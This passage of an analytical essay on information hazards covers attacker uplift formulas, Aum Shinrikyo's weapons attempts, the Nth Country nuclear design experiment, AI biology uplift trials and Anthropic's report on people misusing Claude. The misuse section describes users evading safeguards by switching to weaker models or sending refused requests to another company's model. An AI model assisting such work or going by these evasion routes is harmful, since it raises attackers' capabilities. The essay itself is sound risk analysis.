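The two cases can differ greatly, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose five skilled enemies could all apply a fact, and each has a 95% chance of finding it anyway. Publication adds 5 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.25 capable attackers on average. Now suppose 2,000 unskilled people mean harm, one in twenty of them could apply the fact if told it, and a fifth of those would have found it alone. Publication adds 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 80 capable attackers.

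The advice is harder to follow when both populations exist at once, as they do for flaws in widely used software. The publisher then has to add up the extra attackers of each kind, weighted by the harm they could do. The two populations also affect each other, because a skilled attacker who turns a discovery into a tool and shares it raises both *a* and *d* for everyone who receives it.

### What attackers need besides information

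Knowing how to do something is often a small part of doing it. Lewis and colleagues list money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge among the other limits on what someone can do. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, while one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program.

The chances of overcoming each of these limits multiply. Suppose an attack requires money, materials, a working organisation and practical skill, and an attacker has a one in two chance of getting each, given that they already have the ones before it. Then *a* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. Help that guaranteed the skill would double *a* to about 0.12. The same help would raise *a* from 0.5 to 1 for an attacker who already had the other three, so knowledge is most dangerous when it reaches someone who lacks little else.

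Information can also replace another resource. A method that works with cheaper equipment, for instance, reduces the money an attacker needs. Lewis and colleagues consider such information particularly hazardous when a lack of that resource is what holds attackers back.

*Tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, is the limit that experts dispute most. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the proliferation researcher Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and concluded that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. In a later book with the same title, she summed up the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration". Programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much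 governments invested.

Smaller programmes in South Africa and in the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo met the same obstacles. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy makes these obstacles worse, because people who have to hide their work cannot share knowledge freely. On this view, an organisation can employ experts and still fail because those experts do not work together.

### Aum Shinrikyo

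Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. It had also tried for years to make biological weapons. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a 2011 study of the group, reconstructs both efforts, partly from interviews with former members on death row.

Aum Shinrikyo seemed well placed to develop unconventional weapons. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on such weapons. The head of its biological programme had done graduate research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

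In 1990 Aum brewed a liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it made up to 450 tonnes. The group sprayed some of it from trucks at targets that included Japan's parliament and an airport, but nobody appears to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 the group tried anthrax, again without harming anyone as far as is known. Bleek thinks both attempts most likely failed because Aum never had a dangerous strain, but that several other obstacles would probably have stopped it anyway.

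Aum did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported that Danzig, at the launch of the 2011 study, said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The head of Aum's biological programme knew viruses but had little experience with bacteria, while one of its leading chemists had a master's degree in chemistry. Aum therefore had a low *a* for biological weapons and a higher one for chemical weapons, though even its chemists never got factory production of sarin to work.

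The group's structure also held it back. A few leaders did most of the important work, which kept the programmes secret but cut them off from skills they could have used. The hierarchy allowed quick funding but left technical decisions to people poorly placed to make them. Police were slow to investigate, yet even expecting a raid disrupted the group's work. In 1990 it dismantled its weapons facilities after police arrested three leaders over a land purchase.

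These failures are not very reassuring, because Aum kept trying through accidents and disappointments until it could kill people with sarin. The study stressed this persistence in a passage that Fox News quoted: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error." The group's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, believed that it would have achieved mass production with a few more years.

Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their efforts. Bleek doubts that the warnings were a trick, but Asahara's reaction shows that an attacker's choice of weapon can depend on whom the attacker believes.

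Aum is also a single, very strange case. Bleek counts Aum's attempt and the 2001 letters as the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. He warns that a later group might be less inept.

### How strong a barrier is inexperience?

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue that people rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but needs weeks to months to follow a whole procedure reliably and years to diagnose unfamiliar failures. In their view, the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

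Jia and colleagues point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter the iGEM competition each year to engineer living systems. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, who seldom have access to good mentors.

These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work under good conditions. Students have teachers, working equipment and tested procedures. When an experiment fails, they can ask someone who has seen the problem before. An attacker who has to keep the work secret loses most of this help, much as Aum did. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about how quickly a lone novice could learn.

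The number of degrees better supports a different argument. At the 2022 rate, more than 1.3 million people would earn them in ten years. If one of them decided to do harm, everyone else's inexperience would offer no protection. The barrier for that person would be whatever basic training does not teach.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence has gaps too. A state that fails to produce the weapon it wanted may still have produced something that could kill many people, and a terrorist might settle for less than an army would. Her historical cases also predate recent advances in biotechnology. She is optimistic that further progress will not drastically weaken the barriers, but a reader of her book disputes this in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

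Aum's failure fits part of each account. If it failed mainly because it never had a dangerous strain and went on regardless, better laboratory technique would not have made the programme succeed. That supports SecureBio's view that basic technique is the wrong thing to rely on. But Aum had money, a trained virologist and modest standards of success, and it still failed, so information and basic skills were not enough.

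Judgement and organisation are therefore the stronger barriers. SecureBio maintains that the easiest dangerous route avoids the need for judgement, but this is unsettled. Trials of how far novices get with and without help address that question more directly than counts of graduates or histories of weapons programmes.

### Who misused Claude

Lists of attackers often rest on guesswork, because few organisations get to watch attackers at work. An AI company can see some of what its users ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people whom the company caught misusing its AI model, Claude, between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include most of the familiar types:

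| Actor | What it used Claude for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One politically motivated hacker | Attacks on European parties, media and think tanks | Entered the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Data theft and extortion | One breach exposed data from about 200 customers of a software company |
| A weapons cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Fired a test rocket, apparently without success |
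| A Russian espionage operator | Spying, mainly on Ukrainian and European targets | Targeted more than 20 organisations |

The cases also include firms that sell harm as a service, a type of actor missing from the usual list. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and changed its politics to suit its clients. A client with money but no technical skill can hire such a firm to do the work.

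Anthropic concluded that skill no longer separates states from individuals in computer attacks. The lone hacker, the criminals and the spies each ran campaigns against many victims, which would once have required a team. They used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched flaws. Claude did much of the work, so it replaced staff as well as supplying information. It therefore raised *a* in the formula most for people who had been short of skill and labour.

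That conclusion is more convincing for computer attacks, where investigators could see what the attackers took, than for other kinds of harm. Most of the political propaganda that Anthropic found drew little or no real audience, however cheaply its makers produced it. The propaganda that reached the most people went out on radio and television stations that states already controlled.

The Yemeni cell is an example of an actor missing one ingredient. It already had hardware and engineering knowledge, and it used Claude in place of human programmers. Claude blocked many, but not all, of its requests. An amateur without a rocket would have gained very little from the same software.

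### Five biology cases

Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. One was a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. It presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the second case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The third was a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the other two concerned venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims.

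The company did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. All five projects could serve medicine or public health as well as weapons. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to describe certain agents vaguely in progress reports, which is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation.

The researchers had also disguised their locations. This is weak evidence of a sinister purpose, because Anthropic does not serve their regions and anyone there would have had to do the same to use Claude.

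Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. Asking them might not have revealed that the work was for weapons. Someone listing possible misusers therefore has to consider what an institution might do with a result, as well as what the person asking for help wants.

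*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which respondents named lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, but this does not refute the experts. Claude's biological safeguards aim especially to keep novices away from information on known weapons, and a novice who asks openly for a weapon is easier to stop and makes a less interesting case study.

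### What a provider's cases can show

A well-documented case can show that a certain type of actor exists and has done a certain thing at least once. That is enough to add the type to the list, or to reject a claim that nobody of that type would try. It cannot show how common the type is. Anthropic, for example, chose its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical.

Selection can make a group look more or less common among misusers than it is. Suppose 100 amateurs and 10 state groups misuse a model. The provider detects 50 of the amateurs but only one of the state groups, which are more careful. It then publishes the state case and the two most striking amateur cases. State groups make up 9% of the misusers, 2% of those detected and 33% of the published cases.

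Anthropic reported one broader search, of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. The company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which helps put the five biology cases in proportion. But the search covered only institutions that it had reason to examine, so the result cannot be used to estimate a rate for researchers in general or for terrorists.

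Safeguards also affect the sample. The bird flu researcher used only some of Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on stronger ones blocked such work. The service behind the chikungunya application sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A provider can no longer observe people who switch to a competitor or run a model on their own computers, and it never sees an insider who needs no help.

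Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions. It sells the model, chose what to disclose, and uses these cases to argue for checking the identity of users who want advanced biological help. Its evidence is still valuable, because few outsiders could have collected it. Someone using it to decide whether to publish should treat each case as an example to test the list against, and estimate the number of attackers of each kind from other evidence.

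## Estimating how much the knowledge adds to an attacker's chances

A publisher who has listed the likely attackers still has to estimate how much a particular fact would help each of them. *Uplift* is the attacker's chance of success with the information minus the chance without it:

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Suppose a criminal group has a 2% chance of breaking into a bank's network with the methods it knows, and a 5% chance after reading a report on an unfixed flaw. The report's uplift is three percentage points. Uplift also includes any increase in the harm an attacker can do, as when a group that would have broken in anyway uses the report to steal more.

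The formula for the capability band, *a* × (1 − *d*), is the special case of the general definition in which nobody can succeed without the fact. An attacker's chance of success is then *a* with publication and *a* × *d* without it. The general definition also covers attackers who might have succeeded another way.

Researchers often report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ instead of the difference, and the two can give opposite impressions. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 is tenfold but adds only nine chances in a million. A rise from 40% to 60% multiplies the chance by only 1.5 but adds 20 percentage points. An analyst can multiply an existing estimate of the total risk by the ratio, but needs the difference to add up the extra risk attacker by attacker.

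Information can also persuade more people to try. If ten groups each have a 2% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.2. If a report raises each group's chance to 5% and its publicity draws in ten more groups, the expected number is 1. Of that 0.8 increase, 0.3 comes from the original groups' better odds and 0.5 from the new groups. Uplift experiments recruit people and set them a task, so they measure the change in the odds but not the change in the number of attempts.

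### The hardest missing piece

Most attacks need several pieces of knowledge, which Lewis and colleagues compare to puzzle pieces. The piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are still unknown.

Suppose an attacker needs three facts, and has a 90%, a 50% and a 2% chance of finding them without help. The chance of finding all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.9%. Publishing one of them has very different effects depending on which it is:

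| Fact published | Chance of having all three | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | – |
| The easy one (90%) | 1% | 0.1 |
| The middling one (50%) | 1.8% | 0.9 |
| The hard one (2%) | 45% | 44.1 |

Now suppose that two of the three facts are hard to find, with a 2% chance each, and the third is easy, at 90%. The attacker's chance starts at 0.036%. It rises to 1.8% when someone publishes one hard fact, and to 90% when someone else publishes the other. The second publication adds 50 times as much to the attacker's chance as the first, although the two facts were equally hard to find. So a publisher who goes first and looks only at the immediate effect will think the paper fairly harmless, even though it makes publishing the other hard fact much more dangerous.

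Technical progress can have the same effect as the first publication, so old information becomes more hazardous as techniques get cheaper. Lewis and colleagues give the example of published genomes of dangerous organisms, which pose a greater risk as biologists get better at building organisms from a written sequence.

The hardest piece for an attacker to get may be a technique with many ordinary uses, or the practical skill of making one work, rather than a fact about a weapon. The same calculation applies to information that replaces a scarce resource. If an attacker has a 2% chance of getting an expensive machine, a published method that works without it gives the same uplift as the hard fact in the table.

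### "It's already public"

For information to be highly hazardous, in the view of Lewis and colleagues, it has to add significantly to what is already widely available. Editors and researchers often defend a publication on this ground. Every fact in the paper is public, they argue, so *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the uplift is zero. (This differs from the argument that someone else would publish anyway, which is about the future.)

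The defence that the facts are public works if attackers already have them and believe them. But a fact is public as soon as anyone could look it up, and an attacker still has to find it, separate it from a lot of irrelevant or mistaken material, and decide whether to rely on it.

Suppose there are nine published accounts of a method, only one of which works, and each takes three weeks to test. An attacker who tries them in random order needs five tests on average, or 15 weeks. A review article that identifies the right account cuts this to three weeks without adding any new facts to the literature. For an attacker who can afford only two tests, the article raises the chance of success from two in nine to certainty.

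An expert might quickly rule out most of the nine and gain little from the review. The "already public" defence is therefore stronger when the feared attackers are states than when they are people who could follow a method but not choose one.

How far public sources take someone is partly a matter for experiment. The American government tried it with nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

### The Nth Country Experiment

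After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country" that might be next. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has reconstructed the project from heavily censored reports.

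The physicists had to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant" explosive power, enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could read only open literature, though they could ask for unclassified help with computing and other technical matters. They communicated with the committee monitoring them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow from a weapons expert could have revealed whether an idea was any good.

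The laboratory expected the project to last a year, but it took three, partly because the physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945. They chose it in part because they found it a more appealing problem, and two reviewers remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results. By the end of 1966 they had a final design for a weapon too big for a missile but small enough for a truck or an aeroplane. They then spent months briefing government agencies before anyone told them whether it would have worked. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited their report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". According to Dobson, the explosion would have been on the order of the one at Hiroshima.

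This verdict is open to some doubt. The Nuclear Museum points out that the same two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reported that the physicists' figures disagreed with the laboratory's own detailed calculations, which used computer codes the physicists did not have. The censors removed so much of the critique that an outsider cannot tell how serious the disagreement was.

The experiment did not measure uplift, because it had no second team working with secret documents. It gives a rough idea of *p*₀ for one kind of team at one step, the design. If capable people can complete that step from open sources, stolen secrets mainly save them time.

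But the three physicists were unusually capable. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They had the laboratory's computers and a large library, and they came across what they thought might be security leaks. They also knew from the start that a bomb could be built, which the wartime physicists at Los Alamos had not.

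Building a bomb from a design also requires nuclear material. The report estimated that a plant to produce it would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. For a small country in the 1960s, the design was one of the easier parts, and even perfect blueprints would have added little to its chances of building a bomb while it lacked the material.

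The Department of Energy evidently thought that a list of public sources could help an attacker, even though the information needed for the design was already public. When it released the reports, it withheld the list of published works that the physicists had consulted. Anyone could read those works, but three talented people had spent years finding out which ones mattered, and the list would have saved the next team that work.

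### The Active Site trial

A better test of uplift compares two groups that differ only in the help they get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest such test in a biology laboratory. The test measured whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help beginners do the practical work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

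They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. After everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

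The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the workflow: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

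| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had specified in advance. Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the group with AI models. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Active Site explains that when so few people finish, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially.

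The other measures mostly favoured the AI group. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. This difference was statistically significant, though it was one of many comparisons.

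To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they added because so few people had finished. It gave these estimates of the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀:

| Outcome | Estimated ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability that the models help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |
| All three core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |

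A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right. Under the pooled analysis, a modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

The trial does not show that the uplift was zero. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Such a doubling would have raised success on the core tasks from 6.6% to about 12%.

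### Why the models helped so little

Participants with AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so lack of use does not explain the result. But 40% never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped with a failing experiment. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI models formed a lower opinion of them, and those without became more convinced that AI would have helped.

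LLMs may have failed to help novices in the lab because text cannot teach manual skill, or because the text was wrong. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them, and that only 29 people used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt.

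If 12 of 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41% rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues rightly treat this as an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, people could choose the materials entirely on a computer, and the mid-2025 models often got this choice wrong, so part of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was bad advice.

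### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its outcome: 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the median predictions for the three core tasks with the result:

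| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, and they overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. There were only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups is noisy, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

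The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, so most did not regard the trial as decisive. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

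### Large gains on a computer

A second study from early 2026 had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave beginners hard biology problems to solve at a desk. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI models. Another 47 had scientific and programming experience and typically did one task, either with or without AI models. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

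Access to the models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. The headline claim that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate treats an *odds ratio* as a ratio of accuracies. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%. The gain is still large, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

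On a test of practical virology questions, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the beginners were lowering the models' scores.

This result suggests that information can add something even when it is already public. The comparison group could use the whole public internet and answered about one question in 20 correctly. Access to language models more than tripled that score, even though the models learn mostly from text that people have already written, much of it public.

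In the one exception among the eight sets of tasks, the researchers gave everyone the key published paper. People scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to add because nobody had to find the paper. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from help with searching and selecting, which is work that the "already public" defence leaves out. This evidence is thin because it comes from one set of tasks, on which the participants accidentally missed part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

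### How both results can be right

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Beginners' lack of practical skill, the usual explanation, can account for at most part of this difference.

Suppose that an attacker must first have the right knowledge, with probability *k*, and then do the practical work correctly, with probability *h*, so that the chance of success is *k* × *h*. If AI raises *k* from 5% to 17% and *h* is 10%, the chance of success rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. A trial with 153 people would be very unlikely to detect a difference that small. But the ratio is still 3.4, the same as for knowledge alone, because *h* multiplies both chances equally, and the pooled analysis of the laboratory trial makes any ratio above 2.62 unlikely.

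The better explanation is that AI improved *k* much less in the laboratory. The internet group there had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and plenty of instructional videos, and could see whether their cells had died. If such a person has a 60% chance of finding the necessary knowledge without AI, even perfect advice can raise the chance of success by a factor of only 1.67. The AI's advice was also far from perfect. A wrong answer that would lose one mark on a test can set a beginner back days in the laboratory before anyone notices, and the beginner may not know what to ask next.

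On this account, both studies were correct but measured different things. AI helps most when an answer is hard to look up but easy to use. It is still unclear how well scores on computer-based tests track ability in a laboratory. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) examines how far current tests are from estimating real-world risk. Turner and others have received a grant to investigate the link (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026).

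### A later trial with a different baseline

By November 2026, AI companies were running small uplift trials of their own before releasing a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which beginners tried to plan the production of a biological weapon. Nobody did any laboratory work or tested the plans, and Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

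Reflection compared its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than with the internet. This comparison is new, and Reflection chose it to find out what releasing Beam would add to what people could already use. This is the "already public" argument applied to AI. It is a fair way to measure the effect of one release, provided that attackers can get and use Kimi K3.

Small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed if every company compares its release only with the one before. If each of five releases raises an attacker's chances by a factor of 1.2 over the previous one, each company can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the chances by a factor of about 2.5. Someone has to keep measuring against the original baseline to detect the total increase.

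### Objections to the trials

**Beginners may be the wrong people to study.** The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters were both trained scientists. People with some training can spot bad advice and ask better questions, and they may lack only one piece of the knowledge they need. They are also likely to benefit from a new AI model sooner than beginners, so a society that waits for beginners to succeed may recognise the danger late.

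The reply is that there are far more beginners, so small gains for each of them can outweigh large gains for a few experts. A trial of beginners cannot show which gains matter more, and a co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation group METR, accepts that the trial addressed only one kind of threat. Trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

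**The models tested are out of date.** This is the most serious objection to using the laboratory result as a guide to the present. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of computer-based biology that needs both scientific and programming skill, found that leading models matched or exceeded human experts by June 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly written questions better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. The forecasters' guess of 7% for a repeat in 2026 may well be too low, since progress on computer tests has tended to exceed such forecasts.

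The only way to find out is to run another trial. The first took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The co-author writing for METR therefore proposes regular trials, perhaps every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model. This makes sense for models that stay on a company's servers, where the company can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but it does not help with a model that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw the copies.

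**The trial's success rates are higher than a real attacker's would be.** The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate exercises, and simplified some of them. Its virus was harmless and easier to make than a dangerous one. Participants also didn't have to avoid the police or spread anything.

Other features of the study have the opposite effect. The participants were students paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the programme. They could not work on the tasks at home, ask a question on a forum or write to an expert. They also had to stop after eight weeks, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept going for years.

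These features affect both groups alike, so they distort the success rates more than the ratio between them. Even so, a ratio measured in the laboratory may not hold for real attacks. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25%, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimated risk only slightly more than doubled when laboratory success rose fivefold, presumably because the forecasters thought other obstacles would remain.

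### An illustrative estimate of harm

To turn a ratio into expected harm, let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack without the information, *D* the deaths it would cause and *r* the ratio by which the information raises the chance. The extra expected deaths each year are:

*p* × *D* × (*r* − 1)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a 0.1% chance of an attack that would kill a million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year. If AI models raise that chance by a factor of 1.4, roughly the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial, expected deaths rise to 1,400 a year. The additional 400 is a long-run average, and most years would have no deaths from such an attack.

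Varying the factor across the trial's interval moves the answer a long way:

| Factor | Expected deaths a year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end) | 740 | −260 |
| 1 (no effect) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.4 (pooled estimate, rounded) | 1,400 | +400 |
| 2.62 (upper end) | 2,620 | +1,620 |

A negative number is plausible because bad advice can waste an attacker's time. The factor of 1.4 is for a single typical task, but an attacker has to complete a whole sequence of tasks. The estimate for the three core tasks, 1.32, gives 320 extra deaths, with a range from 310 fewer to 1,350 more.

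Using a factor of 1 because the trial found "no significant difference" would ignore the chance that the models help attackers. If the true factor is equally likely to be 1 or 2.6, the expected addition is 800 deaths a year. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it tends to be worse than overestimating it.

Two of the assumptions probably make the estimate of 400 deaths too high. The first is that the factor applies to the whole risk, although the trial studied only beginners. If beginners account for a quarter of the risk, and the models do nothing for anyone else, the estimate falls to 100. The second is that a gain in the laboratory carries over in full to attacks. The forecasters' answers imply that a fivefold gain in the laboratory raises the risk of an attack by a factor of only about the square root of five.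 If the same relationship held for smaller gains, 1.4 would become about 1.18, and the 400 deaths would become about 180. A trial of newer models could easily raise the estimate again.

The baseline matters even more than the factor. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates for a large human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The attack in this example is a different event, but the range gives an idea of how far informed people disagree. With a factor of 1.4 and a million deaths, a baseline of 0.005% gives 20 extra deaths a year, and 1% gives 4,000. A bigger trial could narrow the range for the factor, but no trial can measure how many people will want to attack.

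## Weighing what defenders gain from the same knowledge

An estimate of uplift counts only what attackers gain. A report on a flaw in a bank's software also reaches the engineers who can repair it, so it may prevent more thefts than it enables. Shevlane and Dafoe call this comparison the *offence-defence balance of knowledge*. Scholars of international relations had long asked whether a weapon such as the machine gun makes attack easier than defence, and Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same about a finding or a design.

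Comparing what attackers and defenders gain from knowledge accounts only for its effect on security. Openness also speeds up science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so knowledge that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### Questions about defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway. A publication can give them an idea for a defence or simply alert them to a threat. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody had noticed this one, but nearly worthless when a technology has only one obvious misuse. Some defenders, such as large technology companies, also employ enough researchers to make many discoveries themselves.

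The next question is how many more people would work on a fix because of a warning. A team that is already too busy to repair the flaws it knows about may do little with another one.

For defenders to benefit from the knowledge, a fix also has to exist. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Detecting an attack is sometimes enough, though some attacks are too powerful for any defence to withstand.

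Finally, someone has to spread the fix. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing its code once, but a weakness in a door lock remains until each owner replaces the lock. Fixes that require people to change their habits are the hardest to spread.

A simple formula combines these questions. Let *w* be the chance that defenders would have learned of the weakness anyway, *f* the chance that a fix works, and *s* the share of people at risk who receive it. Let *m* be the factor by which publication multiplies the harm to people who stay unprotected. Publication neither raises nor lowers total harm when:

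*m* = (1 − *w* × *f* × *s*) / (1 − *f* × *s*)

The numbers below are invented.

| Weakness | *w* | *f* | *s* | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw with an automatic update | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Door lock in thousands of buildings | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Weapon with no defence | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

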